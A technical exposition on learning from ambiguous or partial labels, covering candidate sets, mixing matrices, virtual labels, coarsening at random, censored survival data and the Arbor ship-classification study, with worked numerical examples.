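He applies this to four scenarios in which each true answer has its own unknown error rate.

| Scenario | What annotators do | Basic habits | Possible marks | One loss for all rates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Give one label, sometimes a random wrong one | 6 | 3 | No |
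| C | Give the true label or leave the item blank | 6 | 4 | No |
| D | Give the true label with no distractor, one or both | 9 | 7 | No |
| E | Give the true label with at most one random distractor | 6 | 6 | Yes |

If developers know the rates, they can build a proper loss for all four, except at special values of the rates that make the columns of M dependent. The failures come from marking habits that different answers share. In scenario C, for example, "always blank" is a possible habit for every answer, and the loss for a blank cannot equal L(A), L(B) and L(C) at once.

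Suppose the true probabilities in scenario C are (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and annotators leave blank 60% of the items whose true answer is A but only 20% of the others. Each label then appears on 20% of all items, and the remaining 40% are blank. The proportions would be the same if each answer had a true probability of one third and a blank rate of 40%. A model trained only on the labeled items will predict one third for each answer in both cases, which is badly wrong in the first. Discarding the blanks is harmless only if all three answers have the same blank rate.

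### The cost of a wrong assumption

People don't usually choose distractors at random. Someone looking at a husky is more likely to add "wolf" than "cat". Cid-Sueiro gives an example of what happens when developers use the loss for random distractors anyway. When A is true, his annotators add B with probability 0.4 and C with probability 0.1. When B is true, they add A with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.2. When C is true, they add A or B with probability 0.2 each. Otherwise, they mark only the true answer.

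If the true probabilities of A, B and C are (0.45, 0.15, 0.40), the average virtual label is (0.465, 0.285, 0.25), which is then the best report. It ranks B above C, although C is more than twice as likely. Most of the error comes from items where A is true. Their virtual labels average to (1, 0.3, −0.3) instead of (1, 0, 0), which moves 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.135 of probability from C to B.

Choosing another strictly proper loss does not help. The expected loss is the same as if the truth were the average virtual label, so the Brier and logarithmic versions are both minimised at (0.465, 0.285, 0.25). Cid-Sueiro states this without exceptions, but it requires the average virtual label to be a valid list of probabilities. If A were certain, the average would be (1, 0.3, −0.3), which no model can output. The Brier version would then be minimised at (0.85, 0.15, 0), while the logarithmic version would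 have no minimum, because its expected loss keeps falling as the probability given to C approaches zero.

The developers could not detect their mistake from the marks on this question. True probabilities of (0.465, 0.285, 0.25), combined with random distractors at rates of about 52% for A, 74% for B and 4% for C, produce exactly the same set frequencies. Because the loss allows for so many unknown marking habits, the data provide little means of testing the assumption it relies on.

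Some wrong assumptions distort the probabilities but keep their order. Suppose annotators give single labels, 30% of which are wrong, with the errors split evenly between the other two answers. A model trained as if the labels were clean will predict (0.535, 0.26, 0.205) when the truth is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). It is underconfident but still ranks the answers correctly. This example contradicts the conclusion in Cid-Sueiro's 2012 paper that a wrong ambiguity set always shifts the boundaries between decisions.

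Cid-Sueiro and colleagues (2014) replace it with an exact condition. The probabilities keep their order if the average virtual label equals the true probabilities multiplied by a positive number, plus the same constant for every answer. The plain sum over the members of a set meets this condition for the annotators in the first table, so its best report, (0.49, 0.28, 0.23), had the right order. They recommend that sum for developers who only need a ranking or a single best guess, provided each answer enters the set independently and the true one is more likely to enter than any other.

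### Why the theory does not depend on sets

Frongillo and Kash derive the result for a fixed M from a more general theorem about truthful reporting. They consider any reward whose expected value is a linear function of the hidden truth plus a constant. For each fixed report, the expected reward plotted against the truth is a straight line if there are two possible answers and a flat plane if there are more. If the reward is truthful, an honest forecaster gets the highest expected reward available at each truth, and the maximum of many lines or planes is always a convex, bowl-shaped surface. Truthful rewards are therefore exactly those in which each report corresponds to a plane touching the same bowl from below. Turning this picture upside down gives the Savage form for losses.

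Their theorem applies to marks because the marks' probabilities, s = M q, are linear in the hidden answer's probabilities, q. The argument doesn't require the marks to be sets, so the theorem would also apply to a blank, a noisy label or a rating whose probabilities were linear in q.

They also show that developers gain little by ruling out some probabilities in advance. For example, a developer might know that the probability of an event is either 0.1 or 0.9. Any score that is proper for those two values can be extended to one that is proper for every value between them, so this knowledge doesn't allow new kinds of score. When the possible probabilities have no gaps, a score that discourages every small departure from the true probability also discourages large ones.

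### How many more marks the correction needs

A proper loss guarantees the right answer on average, but a model trains on a limited number of marks. Van Rooyen and Williamson (2018), in *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels*, study the effect of this limit for any *reconstructible* process, meaning one with a left inverse. They correct an ordinary loss by multiplying it by the transposed left inverse, which has the same effect as a virtual label. The method is also common in deep learning, where *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) calls it backward correction. Chiang and Sugiyama (2023), in *Unified Risk Analysis for Weakly Supervised Learning*, place it in a framework that covers fifteen types of incomplete label, including one where annotators say only whether two items belong to the same class.

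Van Rooyen and Williamson prove a bound on the error from a finite sample. The bound grows with the largest absolute value of the corrected loss and shrinks with the square root of the number of marks. If the correction doubles that value, keeping the same bound requires four times as many marks.

This happens with the random-distractor loss when developers only care about accuracy, so that a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0. For the mark {A, B}, L(A) + L(B) − L(C) is 0 if the model answers A or B, and 2 if it answers C. The loss is 2 rather than 1 to make up for cases where the distractor happens to match the model's wrong answer, which then gets a loss of 0.

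A preprint of the work, van Rooyen and Williamson's *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015), gives figures for yes-or-no labels that are wrong with probability σ. When σ is below one half, the largest corrected loss is (1 − σ)/(1 − 2σ). This equals 1.75 at an error rate of 30% and 5.5 at 45%, so the guarantee needs about 3 times as many labels as it would with clean data at the first rate and about 30 times as many at the second.

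They also prove a lower bound on the error of every learning method. The bound depends on how much the columns of the matrix differ, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of the two most different columns. This number is 0.7 for the first table in this section, so any method trained on n of these marks has at least the minimum error that a standard argument gives for 0.7n clean labels.

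The upper bound suggests first buying the type of data for which price times the square of the largest corrected loss is smallest. By this rule, candidate sets with a random distractor are a better buy than clean labels if they cost less than a quarter as much.

### Where a known matrix could come from

All of these corrections require knowing M, or at least that it belongs to a certain family. Cid-Sueiro acknowledges that developers generally don't know M, and says they can't estimate it from the marked data. There are several replies to this objection, each with a weakness.

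Developers can set M themselves by choosing one of the three answers at random and asking the annotator only whether it is correct. If A is true, a "yes" to A gives the mark {A}, a "no" to B gives {A, C}, and a "no" to C gives {A, B}, each with probability one third. This is scenario E with a known rate, and the distractor is random because the developers chose the question at random. M is exact as long as annotators answer correctly, though each reply is less informative than a full label.

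Another option is to estimate M from items whose true answers are known. With ten answers, the full matrix has 10,230 entries, too many to estimate. Developers need only the 100 probabilities that each answer appears in the set given each true answer. If T is the matrix of these probabilities and z is the vector with 1 for each answer in the set and 0 for the rest, the virtual label can be T⁻¹z, provided that T has an inverse.

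For the annotators in the first table, this gives {A, B} a virtual label of about (0.89, 0.89, −0.54) and {A} one of about (1.16, −0.27, −0.27). Like the earlier labels, (1, 1, −1) and (1, 0, 0), these average to the truth, and their weights for pairs are less extreme. But they only work when the inclusion rate for wrong answers is 0.3, whereas the earlier labels work at any rate.

Wang and colleagues used CIFAR-10's known classes to compute the inclusion rates for their crowdsourced labels. The rates differed from one pair of classes to another. This contradicts the usual models for generating artificial candidate sets, which assume either that every set containing the true answer is equally likely or that every wrong answer has the same chance of being added. The rates also depended on whether the researchers combined the ten workers' marks by taking every label that any worker chose or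 by taking the largest single set.

Developers who have true answers for some items could train on them. Clean labels are commonly used to tune an algorithm's settings, but Wang and colleagues found that adding them to the training data was more useful for many of the algorithms they tested. A clean sample too small to train a good classifier may still be large enough to estimate inclusion rates. With 100 known huskies, an estimated inclusion rate of 0.2 for "wolf" has a standard error of 0.04. However, the estimate will be biased if the items with known answers are easier than the rest.

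Developers can sometimes estimate M without any true answers, despite Cid-Sueiro's remark. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, by Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, estimates the error rates for yes-or-no labels from the outputs of a model trained on the noisy labels. Clear cases make this possible. For example, if some photographs unmistakably show huskies, the share of them labelled "wolf" shows how often annotators mislabel a husky.

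Comparing different kinds of items can also help developers estimate how often annotators leave items blank. Suppose annotators either label photographs of huskies and wolves correctly or leave them blank, at unknown rates. Among photographs from a city, 40% get the label "husky" and 16% get "wolf". Among photographs from a forest, the figures are 10% and 64%. Let u and v be the factors that correct the husky and wolf shares for the blanks. The corrected shares must sum to one in each place, so 0.40u + 0.16v = 1 and 0.10u + 0.64v = 1. Solving these gives u = 2 and v = 1.25, so annotators leave half the huskies and a fifth of the wolves blank. The calculation requires data from both places and assumes that each animal's blank rate is the same in both.

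*Diffusion Disambiguation Models for Partial Label Learning* (2025) notes that the matrix of inclusion rates is generally impossible to identify without assumptions like this. Its method repeatedly updates an estimate of the matrix together with guesses at the true labels, but the paper doesn't claim that the estimate will converge to the right matrix in real data. *Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Imprecise Class Labels* (2025) assumes that annotators include each answer independently, which splits the problem into a separate yes-or-no problem for each answer. The paper adds that this approach is invalid when the marks depend on the individual item, as they would if annotators added "wolf" to a blurred photograph of a husky but not to a sharp one.

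The theory allows a different M for every item, but developers would have to know all the matrices or choose a loss whose ambiguity sets contain them. The random-distractor loss still works if blurred photographs have more distractors, but it fails if the extra ones are mostly wolves. Developers who can't justify random distractors may prefer to assume coarsening at random, which means that annotators are equally likely to mark a given set whichever of its members is true.

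## Scoring a forecast of the mark itself

Virtual labels turn a mark into a stand-in for the true answer. Developers can instead turn the model's report into a forecast of the mark. If M is the mixing matrix and the model reports p for the hidden answer, the forecast for the mark is M p. Developers can see the mark, so they can score this forecast with any ordinary proper score. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* calls this method forward correction.

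For the earlier annotators, who add a random distractor with probability 0.6, a report of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) implies a probability of 0.27 for the mark {A, B}. If they make that mark, the logarithmic loss is −log 0.27 = 1.31. If (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) are the true probabilities, this report has an average loss of 1.60 over the six possible marks, while the report (0.49, 0.28, 0.23), which was best under the plain sum over a set's members, averages 1.66. The loss is never negative under this method, whereas the virtual label for {A, B} gave −0.34.

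Let S be a strictly proper score for forecasts of the mark. The marks occur with probabilities M q, so the expected loss of reporting p is S(M p, M q). Because S is strictly proper, this expected loss is lowest only when M p = M q. Reporting q achieves the minimum, so the loss is always proper. It is strictly proper if different reports always imply different forecasts of the mark.

That happens exactly when the columns of M are linearly independent, a condition virtual labels also require. Suppose a weighted combination of the columns is zero, with weights that are not all zero. Each column sums to one, so the weights must sum to zero. Adding a small multiple of the weights to a report that gives every answer some probability then produces another valid report with the same forecast, so both reports always get the same score.

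### Patients who leave a study

Medical statisticians use the same idea for patients who leave a study before the event of interest. If a patient leaves alive after one year, her record in effect marks a candidate set containing every later time at which she might die. Statisticians call this record *right-censored*. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) applies the same cut-off to the forecast before scoring it.

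For example, a model might forecast death in the first year with probability 0.2, in the second year with probability 0.3 and later with probability 0.5. If the study ends after one year, the forecast becomes 0.2 for death during the study and 0.8 for survival to its end. The logarithmic loss is 1.61 if the patient dies and 0.22 if she survives. A model that forecasts 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 has the same losses, because the forecasts differ only after the study ends. Jonkers and colleagues therefore prove strict properness only for the period that the study can observe. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) finds the same limit for studies with one fixed end date. A five-year survival forecast from a two-year study relies on extrapolation, whichever score the developers use.

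Patients usually leave the study at different times, and the record of someone who died in month five does not show when she would have left. This affects the Brier score for "dead within 12 months" but not the logarithmic score, because the logarithmic loss for an observed death is the same for every possible leaving time. Jonkers and colleagues multiply the Brier loss for her death by the probability that a patient still in the study in month five would have stayed past month 12. They estimate this probability separately from the forecasts and hold it fixed.

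Some earlier scores recompute their weights from each forecast, so a false forecast can improve its score by changing the weights. In one of four simulated settings, three of these scores ranked the true distribution last of five forecasts. The scores with fixed weights ranked it first in all four settings.

The method also works for training. Jonkers and colleagues had a neural network generate possible times of kidney injury for intensive-care patients, cut each one off at the time the patient left, and compared the results with the records. The loss for the joint forecast of two kinds of kidney injury was 30.9, compared with 43.4 for a network of the same design that ignored the cut-off.

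These results assume that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, when patients leave is unrelated to when the event occurs. If patients leave early because they are deteriorating in ways the record omits, the forecast that scores best may differ from the truth, and the data generally cannot show by how much.

### Leaving out the marking process

The loss for the patient who left after a year was −log 0.8, where 0.8 is the total probability of the times still possible. Her chance of leaving does not enter the calculation. The same formula for candidate sets is the *total-probability loss*:

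L(S, p) = −log Σ_{j in S} p_j.

For the report (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the mark {A, B}, it is −log 0.9 = 0.11.

Leaving the marking process out of the scored forecast gives this loss. Let m_Sj be the probability that annotators mark the set S when answer j is true. The forecast probability of S is the sum of m_Sj p_j over the answers j in S. Replacing every m_Sj with 1 leaves the sum of the p_j. *The AI&M Procedure for Learning from Incomplete Data* (Jaeger, 2006) calls this approach the *face-value likelihood*, which treats "the annotator marked {A, B}" as if it meant only "the answer is A or B". These sums are not a forecast of the marks, since {A}, {A, B} and {A, C} can all have sums close to one at once.

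### Coarsening at random

In *An Algorithmic and a Geometric Characterization of Coarsening at Random* (2008), Gill and Grünwald credit Heitjan and Rubin (1991) with identifying the weakest condition that guarantees statisticians can ignore the marking process. This condition, *coarsening at random*, requires annotators to be equally likely to mark a set S whichever of its members is true, though the probability can differ between sets. The row for S in the mixing matrix then has the same value, c_S, for every member of S and zero for every other answer.

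Under this condition, c_S is a common factor in the forecast probability of S, so the logarithmic loss of the forecast is

−log Σ_{j in S} m_Sj p_j = −log Σ_{j in S} p_j − log c_S.

The last term depends on the mark but not on the report. The total-probability loss therefore differs from the exact loss only by an amount that the model cannot influence, and both have the same best reports. The total-probability loss is proper, and it is strictly proper if the columns of M are independent. Developers can use it without knowing any of the c_S.

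Independence still matters even when coarsening at random holds. If annotators mark every husky and every wolf as {husky, wolf}, coarsening at random holds, but the total-probability loss is the same however the model divides its probability between the two. The proof also needs the logarithm, which turns multiplication by c_S into addition. If developers instead square the difference between 1 and the set's total probability, the best report for true probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) is about (0.78, 0.22, 0), even if annotators always reveal the single true answer.

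Coarsening at random and the random-distractor assumption behind the virtual label (1, 1, −1) can both hold, but neither implies the other. Suppose annotators mark 60% of huskies and 60% of wolves as {husky, wolf}, and give everything else, including all cats, only its correct label. Coarsening at random holds, but the distractors are far from random. If the true probabilities are 0.3 for husky, 0.1 for wolf and 0.6 for cat, the total-probability loss is lowest at those values, while the random-distractor loss is lowest at 0.36, 0.28 and 0.36. If annotators instead choose distractors at random but add them to huskies more often than to wolves or cats, the random-distractor assumption holds and coarsening at random fails, so only the random-distractor loss is lowest at the true probabilities.

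Jaeger (2005), in *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference*, gives an equivalent form of the condition. Once an annotator has marked S, the probability that A is true must be the same as if someone had only learned that the answer is in S. The Monty Hall problem shows how these probabilities can differ. A contestant picks door A out of three. The host, who must open a losing door other than hers, opens B, so she observes {A, C}. If the prize is behind C, the host had to open B. If it is behind A, he chose between B and C by tossing a coin. She is therefore twice as likely to observe {A, C} when the prize is behind C. Treating the observation as only "A or C" gives each door a probability of one half, but the correct values are one third for A and two thirds for C. One half would have been correct if the host had chosen at random between the two losing doors before hearing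 her choice.

### "Proper" labels and proper losses

*Learning with Proper Partial Labels* (Wu, Lv and Sugiyama, 2021) calls a labelling problem *proper* if the set S that annotators mark for an item x always contains the true answer, and the probability C(x, S) that they mark S is the same whichever member of S is true. This is coarsening at random applied to each item separately. "Proper" here describes how annotators produce labels, not whether a loss rewards honest reports, so a developer can train with a strictly proper loss on labels that are not proper in this sense.

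C can depend on the item, so annotators may mark larger sets for blurred photographs than for sharp ones. Many earlier methods do not allow this. Wu and colleagues show that several of them assume special cases in which C depends only on the size of the set or is constant. With K possible answers, C is 1/(K − 1) if annotators rule out one wrong answer at random. It is 1/(2^(K−1) − 1) if they choose uniformly among all the sets that contain the true answer and leave out at least one other. *Amortized Variational Inference for Partial-Label Learning* (2025) still assumes that every set containing the true answer is equally likely.

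Wu and colleagues also prove that their condition holds exactly when each member's probability, given the set, is its original probability divided by the set's total. With original probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the mark {A, B}, A gets 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78 and B gets 0.22. This rule is Jaeger's equivalent form applied to one item at a time.

### A false report that the loss rewards

Suppose an animal is a husky (A) with probability 0.6 and a wolf (B) with probability 0.4. The annotator always recognises a wolf but is never sure of a husky, so she marks {B} for every wolf and {A, B} for every husky. This violates coarsening at random because the probability that she marks {A, B} is 1 for a husky and 0 for a wolf.

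The total-probability loss for {A, B} is always zero, because p_A + p_B = 1. The loss for {B} is −log p_B, and this mark occurs with probability 0.4, so the expected loss is −0.4 log p_B, which is lowest when p_B = 1. The forecast of the mark gives {A, B} probability p_A and {B} probability p_B. Its expected loss is −0.6 log p_A − 0.4 log p_B, which is lowest at the true probabilities, p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.4.

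| Reported probability of A | Total-probability loss | Loss of the forecast of the mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 1.42 |
| 0 | 0 | infinite |

Smaller departures from the condition cause smaller errors. If the annotator is unsure of 90% of huskies and 50% of wolves, and labels the rest correctly, then 6% of all items get the single label "husky" and 20% get "wolf". The set {husky, wolf} has no effect on the loss, so the best report for "husky" is its share of the single labels, 0.06/0.26 = 0.23. Discarding the ambiguous items would give the same result.

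Jaeger shows that developers can sometimes rule out coarsening at random without knowing any rates. In the table's example, {A, B} is the only set in use that contains A, so annotators must mark it whenever A is true. Coarsening at random would then require them to mark it whenever B is true as well, so they could never mark {B}, but they do use {B}. The same contradiction arises whenever every set in use that contains one answer also contains a second, and some set in use contains the second but not the first.

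### The Arbor study

Merging datasets can produce this pattern. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Arbor*, describe two collections of ship photographs. One has labels for specific types, such as "container ship", and the other has only the label "cargo ship". Bulk carriers appear only in the second collection, so no image is labeled "bulk carrier". The label "cargo ship" is equivalent to a candidate set of all cargo types. Every bulk carrier has this label, but only some container ships do. A classifier trained with the total-probability loss tends to label bulk carriers as container ships, because the specific labels reward it for naming known types and nothing rewards it for leaving the type open.

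Arbor, the method that Mohammad and Younis propose, scores a forecast of the label. It adds a class for "cargo ship, unknown type", which stands for all the types that never get a specific label. They call these classes *novel* and the others *known*. If a known type gets only the general label with probability r, the loss for the label "cargo ship" is

−log(p_unknown + r × p_known),

where p_known is the total probability of the known types. A separate part of the network, which they call a gate, decides how to divide the probability between known and unknown types.

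Mohammad and Younis tested Arbor on photographs of cars, birds (the CUB dataset), aircraft, the mixed subjects of CIFAR-100, and the species in iNaturalist-2019. In every group of two or more classes, they made one class novel. For 90% of the remaining training images, they kept only the group label. All the methods used the same pretrained image features. For novel-class images, they counted an answer as correct if it named the group and no specific class. For known-class images, they checked whether the most probable specific class was right.

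They compared Arbor with seven classifiers designed for class hierarchies and with four other methods. The uniform target method trains the model to spread a group label evenly over the group's classes. Hierarchical novelty detection adds an unknown class to every group and assigns all group labels to that class. The Elkan–Noto correction starts from a classifier trained on the labels as they stand, and divides the probability of each specific label by the share of images that keep a specific label. The two-stage method combines this correction with the most accurate of the seven classifiers. Each cell in the table gives novel-class accuracy, then known-class accuracy, in per cent.

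| Method | Cars | CUB | CIFAR-100 | Aircraft | iNaturalist-2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven hierarchical classifiers (range) | 6–14 / 80.4–85.1 | 10–17 / 70.7–75.9 | 17–81 / 87.3–90.8 | 6–17 / 76.2–79.1 | 28–35 / 59.8–64.6 |
| Uniform target | 39 / 79.9 | 24 / 63.7 | 67 / 75.3 | 42 / 78.4 | 46 / 46.7 |
| Hierarchical novelty detection | 68 / 73.8 | 45 / 63.7 | 78 / 81.6 | 57 / 70.8 | 43 / 44.1 |
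| Elkan–Noto correction | 77 / 73.8 | 68 / 63.7 | 78 / 81.6 | 78 / 70.8 | not run |
| Two-stage | 66 / 83.9 | 72 / 74.5 | 75 / 90.8 | 76 / 79.1 | not run |
| Arbor | 85 / 84.6 | 76 / 74.2 | 80 / 87.6 | 83 / 78.4 | 68 / 59.4 |

The most direct test of the total-probability loss is a version of Arbor without the unknown class. On the four smaller datasets, this version recognised between 0 and 3% of novel-class images, although its known-class accuracy was one to two points higher. The hierarchical classifier's 81% on CIFAR-100 depended largely on which classes were novel. Its score fell to 51% when Mohammad and Younis chose them at random.

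One drawback of Arbor that the known-class figures don't show is that it more often stops at the group. On Cars, its final answer named the exact class for 61% of known-class images, against 77% for the best hierarchical classifier. But over all the test images, 11% of its answers were wrong, against 22% for the hierarchical classifier with the fewest errors. On CIFAR-100, Arbor was wrong more often, with 10% of its answers wrong against 6% for the best hierarchical classifier.

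### Why the labels only give an upper bound

Arbor needs the rate r, and the labels do not determine it. Suppose a large group of photographs all show container ships, and 10% have the label "container ship" while 90% have "cargo ship". The true rate is 0.9. But if only 20% of the photographs showed container ships and the rest showed bulk carriers, a rate of 0.5 would produce the same labels, because half of 20% is 10%. A rate of zero would also produce them if 10% of the photographs showed container ships. A rate of 0.95 is impossible, because even if every photograph showed a container ship, only 5% would have the specific label.

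Mohammad and Younis prove this in general. The labels would be the same if a known class with probability p and rate r instead had any lower rate r′ and probability p(1 − r)/(1 − r′), with the remainder going to the novel classes. The labels can therefore be used to show that an assumed rate is too high, but never that it is too low.

The husky and wolf example has the same problem. Annotators mark {A, B} 60% of the time and {B} 40% of the time. The probability of B could be anything from 0.4, if they recognise every wolf, to 1, if they are unsure of 60% of wolves. Minimising the total-probability loss gives 1, the only value consistent with coarsening at random. The forecast of the mark gave 0.4 only because the developers knew how the annotator behaved. Jaeger states the general result in his 2006 paper that the marks can never refute coarsening at random if the true probabilities could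 be anything.

Outside knowledge about the true probabilities can make coarsening at random testable. Jaeger gives an example with two independent yes-or-no variables, which are "yes" with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2. The first is always recorded. The second is always recorded when the first is "no". When the first is "yes", the second is missing every time it is "no" and half the time it is "yes". The total-probability loss estimates the second probability as 0.27. If developers know that the variables are independent, they can estimate it using only the records in which the first is "no". This gives 0.2 instead of 0.27, which contradicts coarsening at random.

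Mohammad and Younis estimate r by assuming that the classes in a group are equally common. If a group of four classes has 240 images, each class should have about 60, so for a known class with six specific labels, the estimate of r is 0.9. On Cars, CUB and Aircraft, each class kept only four to seven specific labels, and estimating r separately for each class reduced known-class accuracy by 9 to 22 points. Arbor therefore uses one pooled estimate for the whole dataset.

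Pooling causes errors when the rates differ. In a test with rates from 80% to 98%, Arbor gave only the group for 68 to 80% of images from the third of known classes with the highest rates, and for 7 to 43% from the third with the lowest. The rate may also depend on the image, since people may use iNaturalist's own genus-level labels when a photograph is hard to identify. On those labels, Arbor recognised 49% of images of novel species and hierarchical novelty detection recognised 56%. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) similarly warns that one shared correction may fail if annotators' error rates vary with the item as well as the true answer.

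### Do human annotators coarsen at random?

Developers could satisfy the condition by choosing a menu at random before the annotator sees the item. One menu might list "husky or wolf" and "cat", while another might list "husky" and "wolf or cat". The annotator ticks the entry that contains the true answer. The entries within each menu do not overlap, so the mark depends only on the menu and the entry. Statisticians call this *coarsening completely at random*.

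Jaeger proves in his 2005 paper that only processes whose marks follow this pattern can satisfy coarsening at random robustly, meaning that the condition still holds when the probabilities of the random steps change. Any other process satisfies it only when certain probabilities balance exactly. For example, annotators might toss a fair coin to choose which of two distractors to add, so that the set {husky, wolf} has probability one half whether the correct answer is "husky" or "wolf". If they start adding "wolf" to 60% of huskies but still add "husky" to half of the wolves, the condition fails. Jaeger argues that developers who know little about their annotators usually have no grounds for assuming such a balance.

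In response to this result, Gill and Grünwald object that a fair coin is a natural device and needs no fine-tuning. They describe a procedure that can generate every process satisfying the condition. It first picks a random collection of sets in which every answer belongs to the same number of sets. It then chooses uniformly among the sets that contain the truth. For example, the sets {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C} form such a collection, because each answer belongs to two of them. However, the number of sets that each answer must belong to can grow exponentially with the number of answers. Gill and Grünwald therefore agree with Jaeger that processes that satisfy coarsening at random, but not completely at random, will be very rare in practice.

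An annotator's doubt depends on her evidence rather than on chance. If a photograph is equally compatible with a husky and a wolf, and she has no other information, she must mark both to be certain of including the truth. She can safely leave one out only if she has information that the model lacks, such as where the photograph was taken. Coarsening at random then requires this information to be equally likely to settle the question for huskies and for wolves. If a zoo sign sometimes proves that the animal is a wolf, but nothing ever proves that it is a husky, the total-probability loss will favour wolves.

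The condition fails if people mark {cat, dog} more often for true cats than for true dogs. It can hold even when people confuse some pairs of classes more often than others, as they do in the crowdsourced CIFAR-10 labels. Dataset builders can also violate it unintentionally. Wang and colleagues describe candidate sets for the age of a face that combine ten people's guesses with the true age. If a set contains 30, 31, 32, 33 and 45, the true age is probably 45, since anyone guessing is unlikely to have chosen it. The total-probability loss does not use this information.

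Developers have more control when they choose the question. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses marks that rule out one wrong option in a multiple-choice question. Its procedure shuffles the options and picks which wrong option to rule out uniformly at random, so each remaining set is equally likely whichever of its members is right. Asking people for the "most plausible wrong option" would break this condition. With the options "husky", "wolf" and "cat", people would rule out "wolf" for nearly every husky but perhaps for only half of the cats, so the remaining set {husky, cat} would be evidence for "husky".

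## Averaging, picking and negative weights in real training

Candidate sets made by ruling out a wrong option at random are a good test of the losses people use in practice. Developers know exactly how these sets arose, so any error in the best report must come from the loss. Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, with hidden-answer probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Each annotator marks the true answer and one of the two wrong answers, chosen by a fair coin toss.

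When A is true, half the sets are {A, B} and half are {A, C}. When B is true, half are {A, B} and half are {B, C}. The set {A, B} therefore has probability 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, {A, C} has 0.4 and {B, C} has 0.1.

### Three losses on one question

The table shows three ways of applying the logarithmic score to these sets. Averaging takes the mean loss over the members of the set. Picking counts only the member to which the model gives the highest probability. The virtual-label loss, built earlier for random distractors, gives a negative weight to the answer outside the set.

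| Set | Probability | Averaging | Picking | Virtual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 0.5 | −½ ln p_A − ½ ln p_B | −ln max(p_A, p_B) | −ln p_A − ln p_B + ln p_C |
| {A, C} | 0.4 | −½ ln p_A − ½ ln p_C | −ln max(p_A, p_C) | −ln p_A − ln p_C + ln p_B |
| {B, C} | 0.1 | −½ ln p_B − ½ ln p_C | −ln max(p_B, p_C) | −ln p_B − ln p_C + ln p_A |

Under averaging, A belongs to sets with a total probability of 0.9 and gets half the weight in each, for a total of 0.45. B gets half of 0.6, or 0.30, and C gets half of 0.5, or 0.25. The expected loss is −0.45 ln p_A − 0.30 ln p_B − 0.25 ln p_C, which is lowest at (0.45, 0.30, 0.25). This ranks the answers correctly, but it gives A a probability of 45% when A is right 80% of the time, and gives C 25% when C is never right. The true probabilities would have an infinite loss, because they assign zero to C and half the sets contain C.

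If the model ranks A first and B second under picking, the expected loss is −0.9 ln p_A − 0.1 ln p_B, which is lowest at (0.9, 0.1, 0). If it ranks C second, the best report is (0.9, 0, 0.1). Both have an expected loss of 0.33, compared with 0.36 for the honest report. The model is overconfident because picking counts every {A, B} set towards A, although B is the true answer in a fifth of them. The loss also doesn't favor B, which is sometimes right, over C, which never is.

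For the virtual-label loss, the weight on A is 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.8, the weight on B is 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.2, and the weight on C is −0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0. The expected loss is −0.8 ln p_A − 0.2 ln p_B, so the best report is the truth. (Strictly, a model can only approach this report, since the loss on a single set is infinite when p_C is exactly zero.)

All three losses lead the model to answer A, so developers can't distinguish them by accuracy, which is 80% in each case.

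### What averaging guarantees

Averaging has a poor reputation in deep learning because a large network can memorise every candidate instead of learning which one is true. In *On the Robustness of Average Losses for Partial-Label Learning*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2021) argue that the problem is largely due to the logarithmic score. This score has no upper limit, so a network that gives a distractor a probability near zero receives a very large penalty whenever that distractor appears in a set.

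They call a loss robust if the classifier that minimises it on candidate sets makes about as few errors as the best classifier trained on true labels. They prove bounds of this kind for averages of losses that have an upper limit. One version assumes that each item has only one possible true answer and that no distractor accompanies it every time. Another allows an item's true answer to be uncertain, but assumes that every set containing the true answer is equally likely. The guarantee is exact for *symmetric* losses, whose sum over all the answers is the same for every report.

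Robustness in this sense concerns only the top answer. The absolute-error loss, for example, is symmetric and equals 2(1 − p), where p is the probability reported for the recorded answer. Its average over the sets in the example is 2(1 − 0.45p_A − 0.30p_B − 0.25p_C), which is lowest when p_A = 1, so the classifier picks the right answer but assigns it probability 1.

The loss that did best in their experiments was generalized cross-entropy, (1 − p^a)/a, which approaches the logarithmic score as a approaches 0 and equals half the absolute-error loss at a = 1. With a = 0.7, averaging leads to a report of about (0.71, 0.18, 0.10), which looks nearly honest only because two errors partly cancel. If annotators always revealed the true answer, the same loss would lead to a report of (0.99, 0.01, 0).

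Getting the order right isn't always enough to make good decisions either. Cabannes, Rudi and Bach (2020), in *Structured Prediction with Partial Labelling through the Infimum Loss*, give an example in which some mistakes are worse than others. It can be read as a grading task with three grades, low, medium and high, where the loss is one point for each step away from the true grade. The true grade is always high. Annotators mark all three grades with probability 5/8, and mark {high}, {medium, high} and {low, high} with probability 1/8 each.

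Averaging gives "high" a probability of 22/48 and the other two grades 13/48 each. The expected loss is 13/48 + 2 × 13/48 = 0.81 for answering "high" and 22/48 + 13/48 = 0.73 for answering "medium". A system that minimises expected loss will therefore answer "medium", although "high" is the only grade that appears in every set.

### Picking the best candidate

Cabannes and colleagues recommend picking instead. Their *infimum loss* is the smallest loss between an answer and any member of the set. For ordinary classification, it is 0 if the answer is in the set and 1 if it is not. They credit Cour, Sapp and Taskar's *Learning from Partial Labels* (2011) with introducing this objective for classification. In the example with A, B and C, always answering A has an expected infimum loss of 0.1, compared with 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C.

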